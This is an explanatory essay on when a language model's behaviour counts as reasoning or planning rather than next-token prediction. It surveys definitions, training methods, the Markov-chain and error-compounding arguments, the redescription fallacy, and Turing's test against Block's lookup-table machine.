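# When a language model's behaviour counts as reasoning or planning rather than next-token prediction

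## What "next-token prediction", "reasoning" and "planning" mean

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. The large ones behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which are layers of simple numerical units joined by adjustable weights. Developers tune those weights on enormous collections of writing. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the leading models match or exceed people on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming, but that researchers who look at the same system still disagree about whether it reasons at all. Some of that disagreement concerns facts about the systems, but a good deal of it arises because people use "next-token prediction", "reasoning" and "planning" to mean different things.

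### From text to tokens and back

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each input token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through its layers. Most current models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to update each token's numbers with information from earlier tokens. In "The keys to the cabinet", for instance, the numbers for "cabinet" can encode that the subject is plural, although "cabinet" itself is singular. The numbers at a given layer and token position are called activations. The network uses the activations at the last position to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. One run from input text to these probabilities is called a forward pass.

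A forward pass yields a probability for each possible next token. A separate rule then picks a token, adds it to the input and starts the next pass. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Raising the temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn, and top-p sampling limits the draw to the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen share of the total probability. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, therefore distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from any particular sample. A wrong answer may be an unlucky draw, and the same network may produce a different answer under different settings.

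The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Suppose each word in "snow will melt" is one token, and a model gives "snow" a probability of 0.001 as the opening word, "will" 0.1 after "snow", and "melt" 0.2 after "snow will". The product is 0.00002, or one in 50,000.

This factorisation is the chain rule of probability. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that it holds for every distribution over sequences. It would hold even for lines by a poet who always chose the last word first. The formula describes how probable texts are, but not how a person or machine produced them.

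### Three claims under one name

Someone who calls a language model "just a next-token predictor" may be talking about its training, its output or its inner workings.

The claim about training concerns the pretraining objective, under which developers adjust the weights to make each actual next token in the corpus as probable as possible. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the standard form, in which training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all the tokens in the corpus. In the snow example, using natural logarithms, the word "melt" adds 1.61 to the sum. It would add only 0.69 if the weights gave it a probability of 0.5.

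The claim about output is that the model produces text one token at a time, each conditioned on the ones before, which engineers call autoregressive generation. Bachmann and Nagarajan warn against confusing this with the training objective, because the network receives different input in the two cases. During training it always gets the true preceding text, whereas during generation it gets its own earlier output, including any mistakes. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) also describes this mismatch. Producing tokens one at a time also doesn't mean that the model processes its context one token at a time. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), a transformer models an autoregressive distribution but computes in parallel, working on all positions in its context at once.

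The claim about inner workings is the dismissive one. It is that the network gets its probabilities by matching surface statistics, meaning which words tend to appear near which others, without anything like inference. Some programs do work this way. A word-count model, for example, counts how often "melt" followed "snow will" in its corpus and uses that proportion as the probability.

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, defends a more careful version for modern networks. Højer describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that takes a context of limited length and returns a distribution over the next token. On this account, output that looks like reasoning reflects regularities learned from the training data. The description is accurate, but it fits anything that maps contexts to probabilities, including a table of word counts and a logic engine that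 works out which token completes a proof and assigns it all the probability. Concluding that the model uses "surface statistics" would also require evidence about how the network computes the function.

Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer a model's inner workings from how it was trained. People who make this inference treat the training objective as a full account of what the system does, and they also overlook the training that comes after pretraining.

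### Training that rewards answers

After pretraining, developers have long fine-tuned models on sample conversations and on human preferences between answers. Many now add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. The model produces whole answers, a program scores them, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more probable.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the procedure in detail. The company's researchers gave a pretrained model a template that asked for working and then an answer, each between its own markers. They sampled 16 outputs per question. Each output received one reward for a correct final answer and another, equally weighted, for the right format. The content of the working did not affect the reward. The algorithm then subtracted the group's average reward from each output's reward and divided by the standard deviation.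 If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 outputs are correctly formatted, a correct output gets about +1.73 and an incorrect one about −0.58. That figure applies to the entire output, including the working. During training, the model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and its working grew much longer.

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer. It began as a prompting technique. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues put worked solutions into the prompt and found that models imitated the format and got more answers right. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022) quotes the caveat from Wei and colleagues that this left open whether the network was "actually *reasoning*". A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning,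 to write a chain of thought before answering. The name refers to this training and doesn't settle whether the model actually reasons.

A current reasoning model still emits one token at a time, but its developers no longer train it only to predict text. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) instead kept the next token of an ordinary document as the training target, and had the model write a chain of thought before each guess. The model earned a reward only when its guess was correct. Judged by its target, this model is strictly a next-token predictor, yet it brainstorms and corrects itself in writing before it predicts.

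### What people mean by reasoning

Psychologists use the word "reasoning" broadly. Drawing on that tradition, *Beyond Accuracy* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024) defines it as "the process of drawing conclusions based on available information". This includes deduction, where true premises guarantee the conclusion (all mammals have kidneys and whales are mammals, so whales have kidneys); induction, which generalises from observed cases; and abduction, which infers the best explanation. In Huang and Chang's example of abduction, someone sees that a car won't start and has a puddle under the engine, and concludes that the radiator leaks.

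Deduction in logic has a stricter standard. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) gives a version for language models in which each step and the answer must follow logically from the input and the earlier steps. The radiator diagnosis is sensible but would fail this standard, because the puddle might have come from somewhere else.

The philosopher John Broome holds that reasoning is something a person does. McHugh and Way (2015) recount his standard example in *Broome on Reasoning*. You say to yourself that if it is raining the snow will melt, that it is raining, and so that the snow will melt. The first two beliefs cause the third, but they could also do so in a way nobody would call reasoning, for example if any thought of rain made you picture slush. Broome says that a reasoner gets from the premises to the conclusion by following a rule, which sets a standard for whether the step is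 correct.

Other philosophers set stricter requirements for reasoning. Paul Boghossian, as Millière and Buckner explain, requires that the reasoner take the premises to justify the conclusion. If language models have no beliefs, then on this kind of account they do not reason, whatever experiments show. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists reject such accounts, partly because the accounts also rule out unconscious reasoning and reasoning by animals.

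The language-model literature borrows from all of this without being very selective. Huang and Chang's survey first defines reasoning as a cognitive process that uses evidence, arguments and logic to reach conclusions or judgements, then in its next section as thinking about something "in a logical and systematic way", with the help of evidence and past experience. Huang and Chang concede that the field has no clear definition for language models, and that papers often mean informal, everyday reasoning, which relies on intuition and common sense, without saying so. Their own focus is "informal deductive reasoning", in which true premises guarantee the conclusion, which is a strange requirement for reasoning that relies on intuition. Højer compares the survey's definitions and objects, fairly, that they leave the meaning of the word unclear.

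Later works differ more in how they define reasoning. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats reasoning in a language model as a kind of text generation, the ability to turn latent thinking into a sequence of written steps. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes reasoning as a recursive process in which each step is a function of the question, some background knowledge and the steps so far.

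Whether a model has reasoned can depend on which of these definitions is used. If a model answers a two-step question correctly without writing any working, it has not reasoned under the text-generation definition, but it may have under Mondorf and Plank's. If a model writes three fluent steps and then the right answer, but the second step does not follow from the first, it has produced the written steps that the text-generation definition requires, but it fails the logician's test.

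Mondorf and Plank distinguish reasoning performance from reasoning behaviour. Performance is the outcome, usually accuracy. Behaviour is how the system gets there, and they include its underlying mechanisms as well as the text it writes, although "behaviour" ordinarily means only what an observer can see from outside. The distinction matters because a system can score well by means that people don't usually call reasoning. Huang and Chang note that for many benchmarks of their day, a programmer could write a set of heuristic rules that scored very well.

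### What people mean by planning

Planning is choosing and ordering actions to reach a goal. People disagree about how much has to happen before the first action. Millière and Buckner describe a demanding notion, common in cognitive science, on which a planner has an internal model of its situation that it can run "offline" to simulate and evaluate possible future states. A commuter who drives home by habit reaches the goal without doing any of that.

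Bachmann and Nagarajan use a less demanding notion, which they call lookahead. A task needs lookahead if the system must work out a later token before it can get an earlier one right. Suppose several roads leave a town and only one reaches the coast. After the first turn a traveller just follows the road, but choosing that turn correctly depends on knowing where the roads end. The traveller could do this without comparing roads, by starting from the coast on a map and tracing a single road back to town. A system might therefore look ahead without simulating or comparing anything, and whether that counts as planning depends partly on how we define the word.

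What counts as an action also varies. It may be a single token, or it may be a command to another program if developers connect the model to tools and feed the results back into its input. Lin cites GeneGPT, a language model with access to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Anyone who claims that "the model" plans should specify whether they mean the network alone or the network with its tools. They should also specify whether the plan is written in the chain of thought, where readers can see it, or exists only in the activations, which researchers call implicit planning.

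### Probes and interventions

Activations are numbers, so researchers need a way to find out what information they encode. One way is to train a probe, a small model that predicts one piece of information from the activations. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with grammatical number. The researcher runs many sentences through the network, records the activations at one layer, labels each sentence by whether its subject is singular or plural, and trains the probe to predict the label. If the probe also succeeds on sentences held back from its training, the activations carry information about number, though the network may not use it. It can also be hard to tell what a probe has learned to detect. Levinstein and Herrmann, whose work Millière and Buckner summarise, found that probes trained to identify true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements.

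An intervention changes the activations during a forward pass and measures the effect on the output. Ablation removes information, steering pushes the activations in a chosen direction, and patching copies in activations from another run. To test whether a network uses grammatical number, a researcher erases the information about number, leaves the rest intact as far as possible, and checks whether verbs stop agreeing with their subjects. Karim Lasri and colleagues did this in 2022 and found that agreement got worse, which is strong evidence that the network had been using the erased information. Interventions can also help diagnose mistakes. If the network produces a plural verb after a singular subject, the probe detects "plural" in the activations, and shifting them towards "singular" corrects the verb, then the error probably came from a wrong internal record of the subject. These inferences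 depend on a clean edit, because an edit that damages other information can make the output worse for unrelated reasons.

### What a usable criterion must do

In this debate, a criterion is a condition that someone proposes as necessary or sufficient for calling behaviour reasoning or planning, or as good evidence for doing so. Several of the definitions above would make bad criteria.

A definition of reasoning has to be one that a system can fail to meet. Unless the recursive definition limits the function that links the steps, every text generator meets it, including the word-count model, because each new token already depends on the question and the tokens so far.

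A test of reasoning must also be one that a system could pass. Højer sketches a way to measure how reliably a model gives high probability to the conclusion that follows from a logical rule, including when the wording changes but the logic stays the same. Højer then says this measurement would only illustrate how stable the kernel is. On those terms, even a perfect score would not be evidence of reasoning, so the measurement can't serve as a test of it.

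The criterion also has to apply equally to people and machines. If it mentions neurons or tokens, or requires flawless logic from a machine but allows lapses in a person, the answer depends on what the system is made of.

It is hard to meet all of these together. Equal treatment requires a criterion that doesn't refer to the generation mechanism, the outward procedure that produces the words. But a criterion based only on the answers would be met by a large enough lookup table. Most of the candidates worth testing require some kind of internal organisation between question and answer, described abstractly enough that either a brain or a network could have it or lack it.

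## Whether generating text one token at a time rules out reasoning

Some critics think a system that writes by repeatedly choosing a next token can't be reasoning, however good the text is. If they are right, nobody needs to test language models for goals, intermediate steps or comparisons between alternatives to find out whether the models reason. The claim has several versions, which rest on quite different premises.

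### Language models as Markov chains

A Markov chain is a process that moves from state to state, where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. In snakes and ladders, for example, where your counter goes next depends only on its current square and the roll of the die.

Højer argues that a language model is a process of this kind, because its Markov kernel takes only the last L tokens as input, where L is the maximum context length. If those tokens are the state, then generating text is a finite Markov chain over token sequences. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, proved that this holds for every autoregressive model, whatever its network architecture. Each step adds a token to the end of the sequence and, once the context is full, drops the oldest one. In their example, the vocabulary is 0 and 1 and the context is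 three tokens long, so there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible states. From 011 the chain can move only to 110 or 111.

Højer also argues that nothing in the pretraining objective makes the model treat logically equivalent texts alike, or give a conclusion high probability whenever the premises are in the context. When a model does behave logically, Højer says, the logic is only "the logic of the data", and it is unreliable, since experiments have found that irrelevant changes to a problem alter the answer. Generating more text doesn't help, in Højer's view, because the model just applies the same function again. For example, if "sat" is the most probable token after "The cat", then under greedy decoding the prompts "The cat" and "The cat sat" lead to the same text. Højer concludes that researchers should replace the word "reasoning" with "inference", in the statistician's sense of generalising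 from a sample.

In a later paper, *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) extend the complaint to reasoning models. They keep "reasoning" in quotation marks and note that the reward used in training doesn't depend on whether the working is valid. They also report a dispute over whether such training makes a model more than "just" a next-token predictor, but they don't take a side.

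The Markov part of the argument is too broad, because if being a finite Markov chain ruled out reasoning, no computer could reason, including one that checks each step of a proof. A laptop running a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by applying the rules of logic, has a finite number of possible states, each defined by the contents of its memory, disk and processor. Its next state depends only on its current state and any input from outside. If the inputs are independent random draws, the laptop fits the definition of a finite Markov chain exactly. If there are no inputs, it is the special case in which every state has a single successor with probability 1. The argument would also rule out reasoning in people if a brain and its surroundings have finitely many distinguishable states, although that assumption about biology and physics is debatable.

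If we accept this and conclude that no computer reasons, the argument is no longer about language models in particular, yet Højer contrasts them with systems that implement "explicit logical mechanisms". The Markov description can't supply that contrast, because it leaves out mechanisms altogether. Zekri and colleagues' toy model illustrates this. They trained a small network on a string of 40 digits in which a digit was 0 if the three before it had an even sum, and otherwise 1. One program could store the right digit for each of the eight possible contexts, and another could add up the three digits. The two programs would have identical transition probabilities for those contexts, although only the second calculates anything.

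A full-scale language model cannot store an answer for every possible context. Zekri and colleagues put the number of non-zero transition probabilities for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, at about 10^9632, against 5 × 10^11 tokens of training text. Most of those transitions start from gibberish, so the comparison somewhat overstates how much the model would need to store. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of contexts that are actually language as T × b^(K−1), where T is the size of the vocabulary, K is the context length and b is the number of tokens that could sensibly come next. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a context of 2,048 tokens and only ten sensible continuations at each point, the estimate is still more than 10^2000. A network that does well on new text must therefore have some method of generalizing from the contexts in its training text. That method might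 be a crude measure of resemblance between texts, or it might keep track of premises and what follows from them, and the term "statistical regularity" covers both.

Højer is still right that the training objective doesn't guarantee logical consistency, whereas the designer of a theorem prover can build it in. That is a good reason to check a model's logic before trusting it, but it doesn't show that the trained network lacks logical procedures. A child's upbringing doesn't guarantee logical consistency either, and that doesn't show that the adult can't reason. Højer concedes that modern networks are much more expressive than simple Markov models and that their structure is hidden from view, but when asking whether this matters, returns to the fact that the model optimises a loss function. The new word, "inference", doesn't settle much either, because outside statistics it means drawing a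 conclusion from premises, which is close to the psychologists' definition of reasoning.

### Whether models only seem to explain

A different objection concerns abduction, the kind of reasoning behind the leaking-radiator diagnosis. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that language models have a "stochastic core" and only an "abductive appearance". They distinguish weak abduction, coming up with a hypothesis, from strong abduction, choosing the best of several.

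Floridi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model replies that the battery may be weak or the engine oil too thick, and that the battery is the more likely cause. They argue that this answer looks like strong abduction but reflects patterns in the many explanations of car trouble the model has seen. It has learned which causes people mention with cold weather, that "because" introduces an explanation, and that people who list possible causes tend to finish by picking one. On this account, the model picks the battery by following that conversational habit, without comparing batteries and oil. A model trained only on astrology would give astrological answers just as readily. They say the same of reasoning models, since the hidden working of a system like GPT-5.1 also consists of tokens.

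If generating text one token at a time rules out reasoning, the reason can't be randomness or the use of probabilities. Floridi and colleagues themselves observe that whether a process counts as random depends on the level of description. If Jones wears a suit exactly when a morning coin toss lands heads, the suits look random to anyone who doesn't know about the coin. Greedy decoding removes the randomness from a language model, and nobody thinks the model starts reasoning when a developer changes that setting. Floridi and colleagues also accept that a Bayesian network, a program that computes how probable various causes are given some evidence, effectively performs inference to the best explanation when it finds the most probable diagnosis.

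So the difference must lie in how a language model arrives at its probabilities. Floridi and colleagues say that models lack explicit representations of meaning, truth and causality, but an account of training and sampling can't establish that. A network might give "battery" a high probability because it has compared the effects of cold on different parts of a car, or because the phrase is common. In both cases, the model then draws a token from a probability distribution.

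Floridi and colleagues' behavioural evidence is more relevant, because it consists of failures we wouldn't expect from a system that weighed explanations. Models guess confidently where a person would say that there isn't enough information. They solve a problem in one format and fail when the format changes. Amirreza Payandeh and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacious arguments unless the prompt asked for criticism, but those models are now several generations old. Floridi and colleagues also treat successes differently from failures. When a model beats people on analogy problems, they suggest that it may have met similar problems in training. They may be right, but someone would have to check the training data. If failures count against reasoning and successes count only as evidence of exposure to similar problems, no result could count as evidence for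 reasoning.

They also concede that language models can recombine known pieces in new ways, though they prefer to call this "statistical inference". People who use "reasoning" in the psychologists' broad sense could accept that description and still call the process reasoning.

### Errors that accumulate

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Meta, has made the best-known mathematical case against generating text token by token. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, supposed that each new token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

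P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Even a small e makes a long answer unlikely to be correct. If e = 0.001, or one wrong token in a thousand, the chance of a correct answer is about 37% at 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% at 10,000. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, expresses the decay as a half-life of roughly 0.69/e tokens, which is about 700 tokens here. Halving the error rate only doubles the half-life. On his slide, LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", and he was still making the argument in September 2025 (PPC Land, *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*).

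A mistake in generated text might be hard to undo. If a model writing out a chess game makes an illegal move, it has to continue from a position that legal play can't reach. According to *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a forum post, the network has no hidden state of mind alongside the text, so any concepts or strategies it forms are "cleared at each step". The next forward pass can form them again, but only from text that now contains the mistake.

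The algebra is right, but whether it applies depends on its assumptions. Miranda lists them: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from one. LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

The result can be very different if errors are not independent. Suppose a model misreads one question in ten. One token in a hundred is wrong in its answers to those questions, and its other answers contain no errors. The average error rate is still one token in a thousand, but 90% of the answers are perfect at any length, whereas the formula gives only 0.005% at 10,000 tokens. The error rate might also fall as the text goes on. If it starts at 0.001 and halves after every thousand tokens, the chance of a flawless text levels off at about 13.5%.

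Grünefeld and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this. They had five small models work through school mathematics problems and logic puzzles, and recorded how uncertain each model was about every next token. On average, uncertainty fell as the models worked, and it fell more steeply when the final answer was correct. For the mathematics problems, a simple classifier used uncertainty over the first 300 tokens to compare correct and incorrect attempts. Given one of each, it ranked the correct attempt higher up to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that errors are concentrated in attempts that show signs of trouble early, rather than occurring at a constant rate across all attempts. But uncertainty about the next token isn't the same as the probability of a mistake, and the early signal may partly reflect mistakes already made.

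The assumption that errors are permanent matters most for reasoning. Miranda proposes replacing it with a chain that has two states, on track and off track, and some chance of recovery. Suppose the model goes off track with probability e = 0.001 per token and, when off track, recovers with probability r = 0.01. The probability of being on track then levels off at r/(r + e) = 0.01/0.011, or about 91%, however long the text gets. Miranda proposes testing this with a program that checks proofs to catch the errors, but reports no results yet. The recovery rate in the example is invented, but any rate above zero keeps the probability of being on track from falling to zero.

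The formula also depends on what "correct" means. If it means that no sentence in the text is false, errors are common, but a solution with a false start may still end with the right answer. If it means that the text can still reach the right answer, a false start isn't an error, because the model can withdraw it in the next sentence. The tokens that do permanent damage are then mostly those that commit the model to a final answer. LeCun's argument requires errors to be both common, as under the first meaning, and permanent, as under the second.

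DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy rose in training while its working became much longer. A lower error rate could reconcile this with the formula, but for a 10,000-token solution to succeed 77.9% of the time without the model recovering from any errors, only about one token in 40,000 could be fatal.

Even if LeCun's formula were accurate, it would only describe how reliable a model is. A person who proves theorems line by line and makes an uncorrected slip in one line out of a hundred will rarely finish a 500-line proof correctly, but still reasons. LeCun's other remarks suggest a deeper objection, that the models lack a plan. In the interview, LeCun describes a better system that would first search for a good answer in an abstract representation and then pass the result to "an autoregressive decoder" to put it into words. That system would also produce its text one token at a time, but unlike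 current models as LeCun sees them, it would search for an answer before producing the first token. Brown University (2026) quotes LeCun as saying that planning requires a world model, which predicts the next state of the world given an imagined action. Whether language models have anything like that depends on their internal organisation.

### Generating a theorem prover's output

More generally, the chain rule of probability can break any distribution over texts into next-token probabilities, including the distribution of texts produced by a system that everybody agrees is reasoning.

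Suppose a program reads a mathematical statement, searches for a proof up to some limit, and prints either "proved", followed by the proof, or "no proof found". In its collected outputs for every statement, each possible next token has a definite probability after any given beginning. A device that picked tokens with those probabilities would produce the same texts equally often. The same is true of transcripts of a person thinking aloud. Nothing in the texts could therefore reveal that the device worked one token at a time.

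To choose correctly between "proved" and "no proof found" as its first token, the device must determine whether the search would succeed before it writes any of the proof. It could do that by running the whole search internally, printing one token, and running the search again for the next. This would be wasteful, but it shows that writing one token at a time does not limit how much computation can come before each token.

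A real network does have such a limit, because each forward pass performs a bounded amount of computation. This restricts which problems it can solve without writing out intermediate steps. The chain rule also does not guarantee that training will find the right probabilities. It proves that token-by-token output is compatible with reasoning, but not that any existing model reasons.

### "It just predicts the next token"

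*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) defines the "redescription fallacy" as arguing that a system can't have a capacity because its operations can be described in less impressive terms, such as statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. By the same logic, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is a collection of firing neurons.

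Millière and Buckner say the argument becomes valid if someone adds evidence that a system of the kind described inherently can't have the capacity in question. For some systems, the description alone is enough to prove this. A program that looks only at the previous two words, for example, can't match a verb to a subject ten words earlier. For a large transformer, "it predicts the next token" isn't enough for such a proof, because it leaves out almost everything about how the network works. Millière and Buckner add that even a detailed account of the architecture, training objective, size and training data often won't settle such questions. They want experiments on behaviour and on the network's internal computations.

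*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) argues that sceptics are wrong to conclude that a model is *just* an autocomplete system from the fact that it is one. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but not just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, and a van Gogh is pigment in oil, but these facts don't make the bill worthless or the painting poor.

Cappelen and Dever also consider a stronger argument, which adds the premise that text prediction fully explains everything the model does. They reply that nobody has such an explanation. They also argue that the sceptic must either count understanding and answering questions among the things the model does, which concedes that it understands, or exclude them, which assumes what is in dispute.

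The first reply is strong, but the dilemma leaves out an option. A sceptic can, without begging the question, describe the behaviour in neutral terms, for example that the model prints the correct answer to 80% of these puzzles, and then look for an explanation that involves no reasoning. For a word-count model the sceptic would find one, because the table of counts accounts for every word the model prints. Nobody has found such an explanation for a large language model, and the phrase "text prediction" only names it without supplying it.

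Both fallacies are faults in arguments, and a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. A heap of hammers and strings fits the same description as the piano but produces no harmony. The missing ingredient can even lie outside the object, as with the banknote, which is valuable because people accept it. Someone who thinks that a language model is more than a text predictor still has to say what more there is to it and find evidence of that. Cappelen and Dever think the evidence is plentiful and that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, but they base this on observing what it does, and pointing out the "Just an X" fallacy doesn't support it.

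### Debunking arguments that keep some force

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) divides arguments of this kind more finely. A debunking argument uses a causal account of how developers trained the model, or of how it produces its output, to argue against inferring a mental capacity from impressive behaviour. Some debunkers claim that the account explains the behaviour without needing the capacity. Others claim that it rules the capacity out, for example by arguing that a model can't feel pain because pain requires a body and matrix multiplication is disembodied.

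To show that reasoning is superfluous in explaining a model's output, a debunker has to establish that the causal explanation, "It was trained to predict the next token", is both incompatible with the explanation in terms of reasoning and better than it. The two are usually compatible. Predicting the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a next-token task and a logic task, and a model could learn to do the first by learning to do the second. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that the causal explanation is also uninformative. It fits whatever the model outputs, right or wrong, so it doesn't help us predict which problems the model will get wrong.

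Some debunking arguments pass these tests. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training on human descriptions of conscious experience plausibly explains in full why models produce such descriptions, and that this explanation competes with the idea that the models are conscious. The same reasoning weakens a model's reports about its own thinking as evidence, and Floridi and colleagues are right on that point. If a model writes "having compared the options, I think the battery is likelier", the sentence is poor evidence that the model compared anything, because such sentences are common in the training text.

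A debunker can also propose a specific shortcut. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon about to operate on his son says "that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. The hypothesis that they matched the question to a familiar template explains the mistake and competes with the hypothesis that they worked the answer out. Unlike "next-token prediction", it also predicts further mistakes wherever the template and the logic give different answers. Grzankowski and colleagues caution that one failure rarely shows that a capacity is missing altogether, since something else may have interfered with it. Experiments can still support or refute the template hypothesis, and Højer's and Floridi's evidence about inconsistent answers is most useful as support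 for hypotheses of this sort.

Arguments that a language model can't reason depend on a premise about what reasoning requires, such as Boghossian's requirement. Both that requirement and the claim that a language model can't meet it are controversial, and neither follows from the fact that the model writes one token at a time. Grzankowski and colleagues defend attributing beliefs and desires to models in an undemanding sense. This gives little support to the claim that models reason, because they list "rational deliberation" with consciousness among the states that may demand considerably more.

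### The independence requirement

Equal treatment of people and machines already counted against criteria that refer to the generation mechanism. These arguments give a further reason to exclude such criteria, and we can call this constraint the independence requirement. One way to apply it is to imagine the theorem prover with two printers, one that prints the finished proof all at once and one that prints it token by token. The prover does the same work in both cases, so a criterion that gives different verdicts is responding only to how the proof is printed.

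The requirement excludes any rule that a reasoner must produce its whole answer at once or be able to erase words it has already written, because a person giving evidence in court can reason but can do neither. It also excludes criteria about the form of output that would favour language models. For example, if reasoning meant generating written steps, a program that prints "first", "therefore" and "so the answer is" around random numbers would count as reasoning, but a person who silently works out the right change would not.

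A critic can still set criteria for how a system is organised internally. The critic may require that the system work out an intermediate result and use it to get the answer, that it represent a goal before acting and that the representation influence its actions, or that it compare several options before choosing. The critic may also require a world model, as LeCun does. None of these criteria refers to tokens or requires all the work to happen in a single forward pass. A system can meet the first criterion by writing down the intermediate result instead of keeping it in its activations, provided that the answer depends on what it wrote.

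How a system generates text can still be evidence about whether it meets such a criterion. A model that can't delete tokens can benefit from settling certain things early, and because its computation per token is limited, it can't carry out some internal procedures on long problems. Researchers can use these facts to predict where a model will fail, then test the prediction.

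## What behaviour alone can show

A criterion based only on behaviour would automatically meet the independence requirement, because it would ignore how a system arrives at its answers. It would also be convenient, since nobody would have to look inside a network or a brain to apply it. Alan Turing made the best-known proposal of this kind.

### Turing's test and Block's machine

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. *Language and Thought* (Rothschild 2024) recounts that René Descartes had already treated conversation as a mark of reason in 1637, arguing that a machine might utter words but could never give a fitting answer to whatever people said to it. Rothschild thinks language models now answer well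 enough to count as reasoning across many subjects. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport 2026) describes a wider disagreement about whether language models have passed Turing's test and whether passing would show that they think.

According to McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, Turing thought passing his test was sufficient for intelligence but not necessary. The philosopher Ned Block denied that it was sufficient. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he first made the test harder, because judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s, for example, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and giving stock replies. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removed the judge and considered defining intelligence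 as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

Block then described a machine that has this capacity. A large team of programmers writes down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. After the next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines so far and prints the fourth line of one of them. It could keep this up for an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply it gives.

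Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He would still count Martians as intelligent if they behaved like us but processed information quite differently. His argument assumes only that some kinds of processing, such as looking up the whole answer, don't count as intelligent.

McDermott objects that people need not have written the table's replies. If scientists built a program that models a human mind, another program could run it on every possible conversation in advance and store the results. The table would then be an "optimized" version of the original, and McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original with mental states can't simply dismiss the idea that the table has them too. This makes Block's verdict that the table has the intelligence of a toaster less obvious, but it gives little support to the claim that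 the table reasons during the conversation. A student who works out the answers at home and copies them from memory in the exam did the reasoning at home.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Some giveaways would be easy to fix. For example, McDermott points out that Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so the table would also have to store a delay for every character. A designer can add to the table any behaviour that somebody can specify in advance, so it is hard to see how a longer list of required behaviours could exclude the machine.

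### How large the table would have to be

Suppose a table only has to answer single messages of 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of entries is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³

or about 10⁹⁴. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store about a hundred trillion replies. Block's own estimate for an hour's conversation, counting only meaningful sentences, was 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

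If we leave out gibberish and again allow ten sensible continuations at each point, the table needs only about 5 × 10²³ entries. But that number grows tenfold with each additional token and passes 10⁸⁰ once the message reaches 77 tokens, the length of a short paragraph.

Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. That is a good answer to anyone who *defines* intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, because one imaginable counterexample refutes a definition. But Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, say that Turing offered no definition and claimed only that any machine that did well in the actual world would be thinking. The size of the table matters a great deal if we treat behaviour as evidence.

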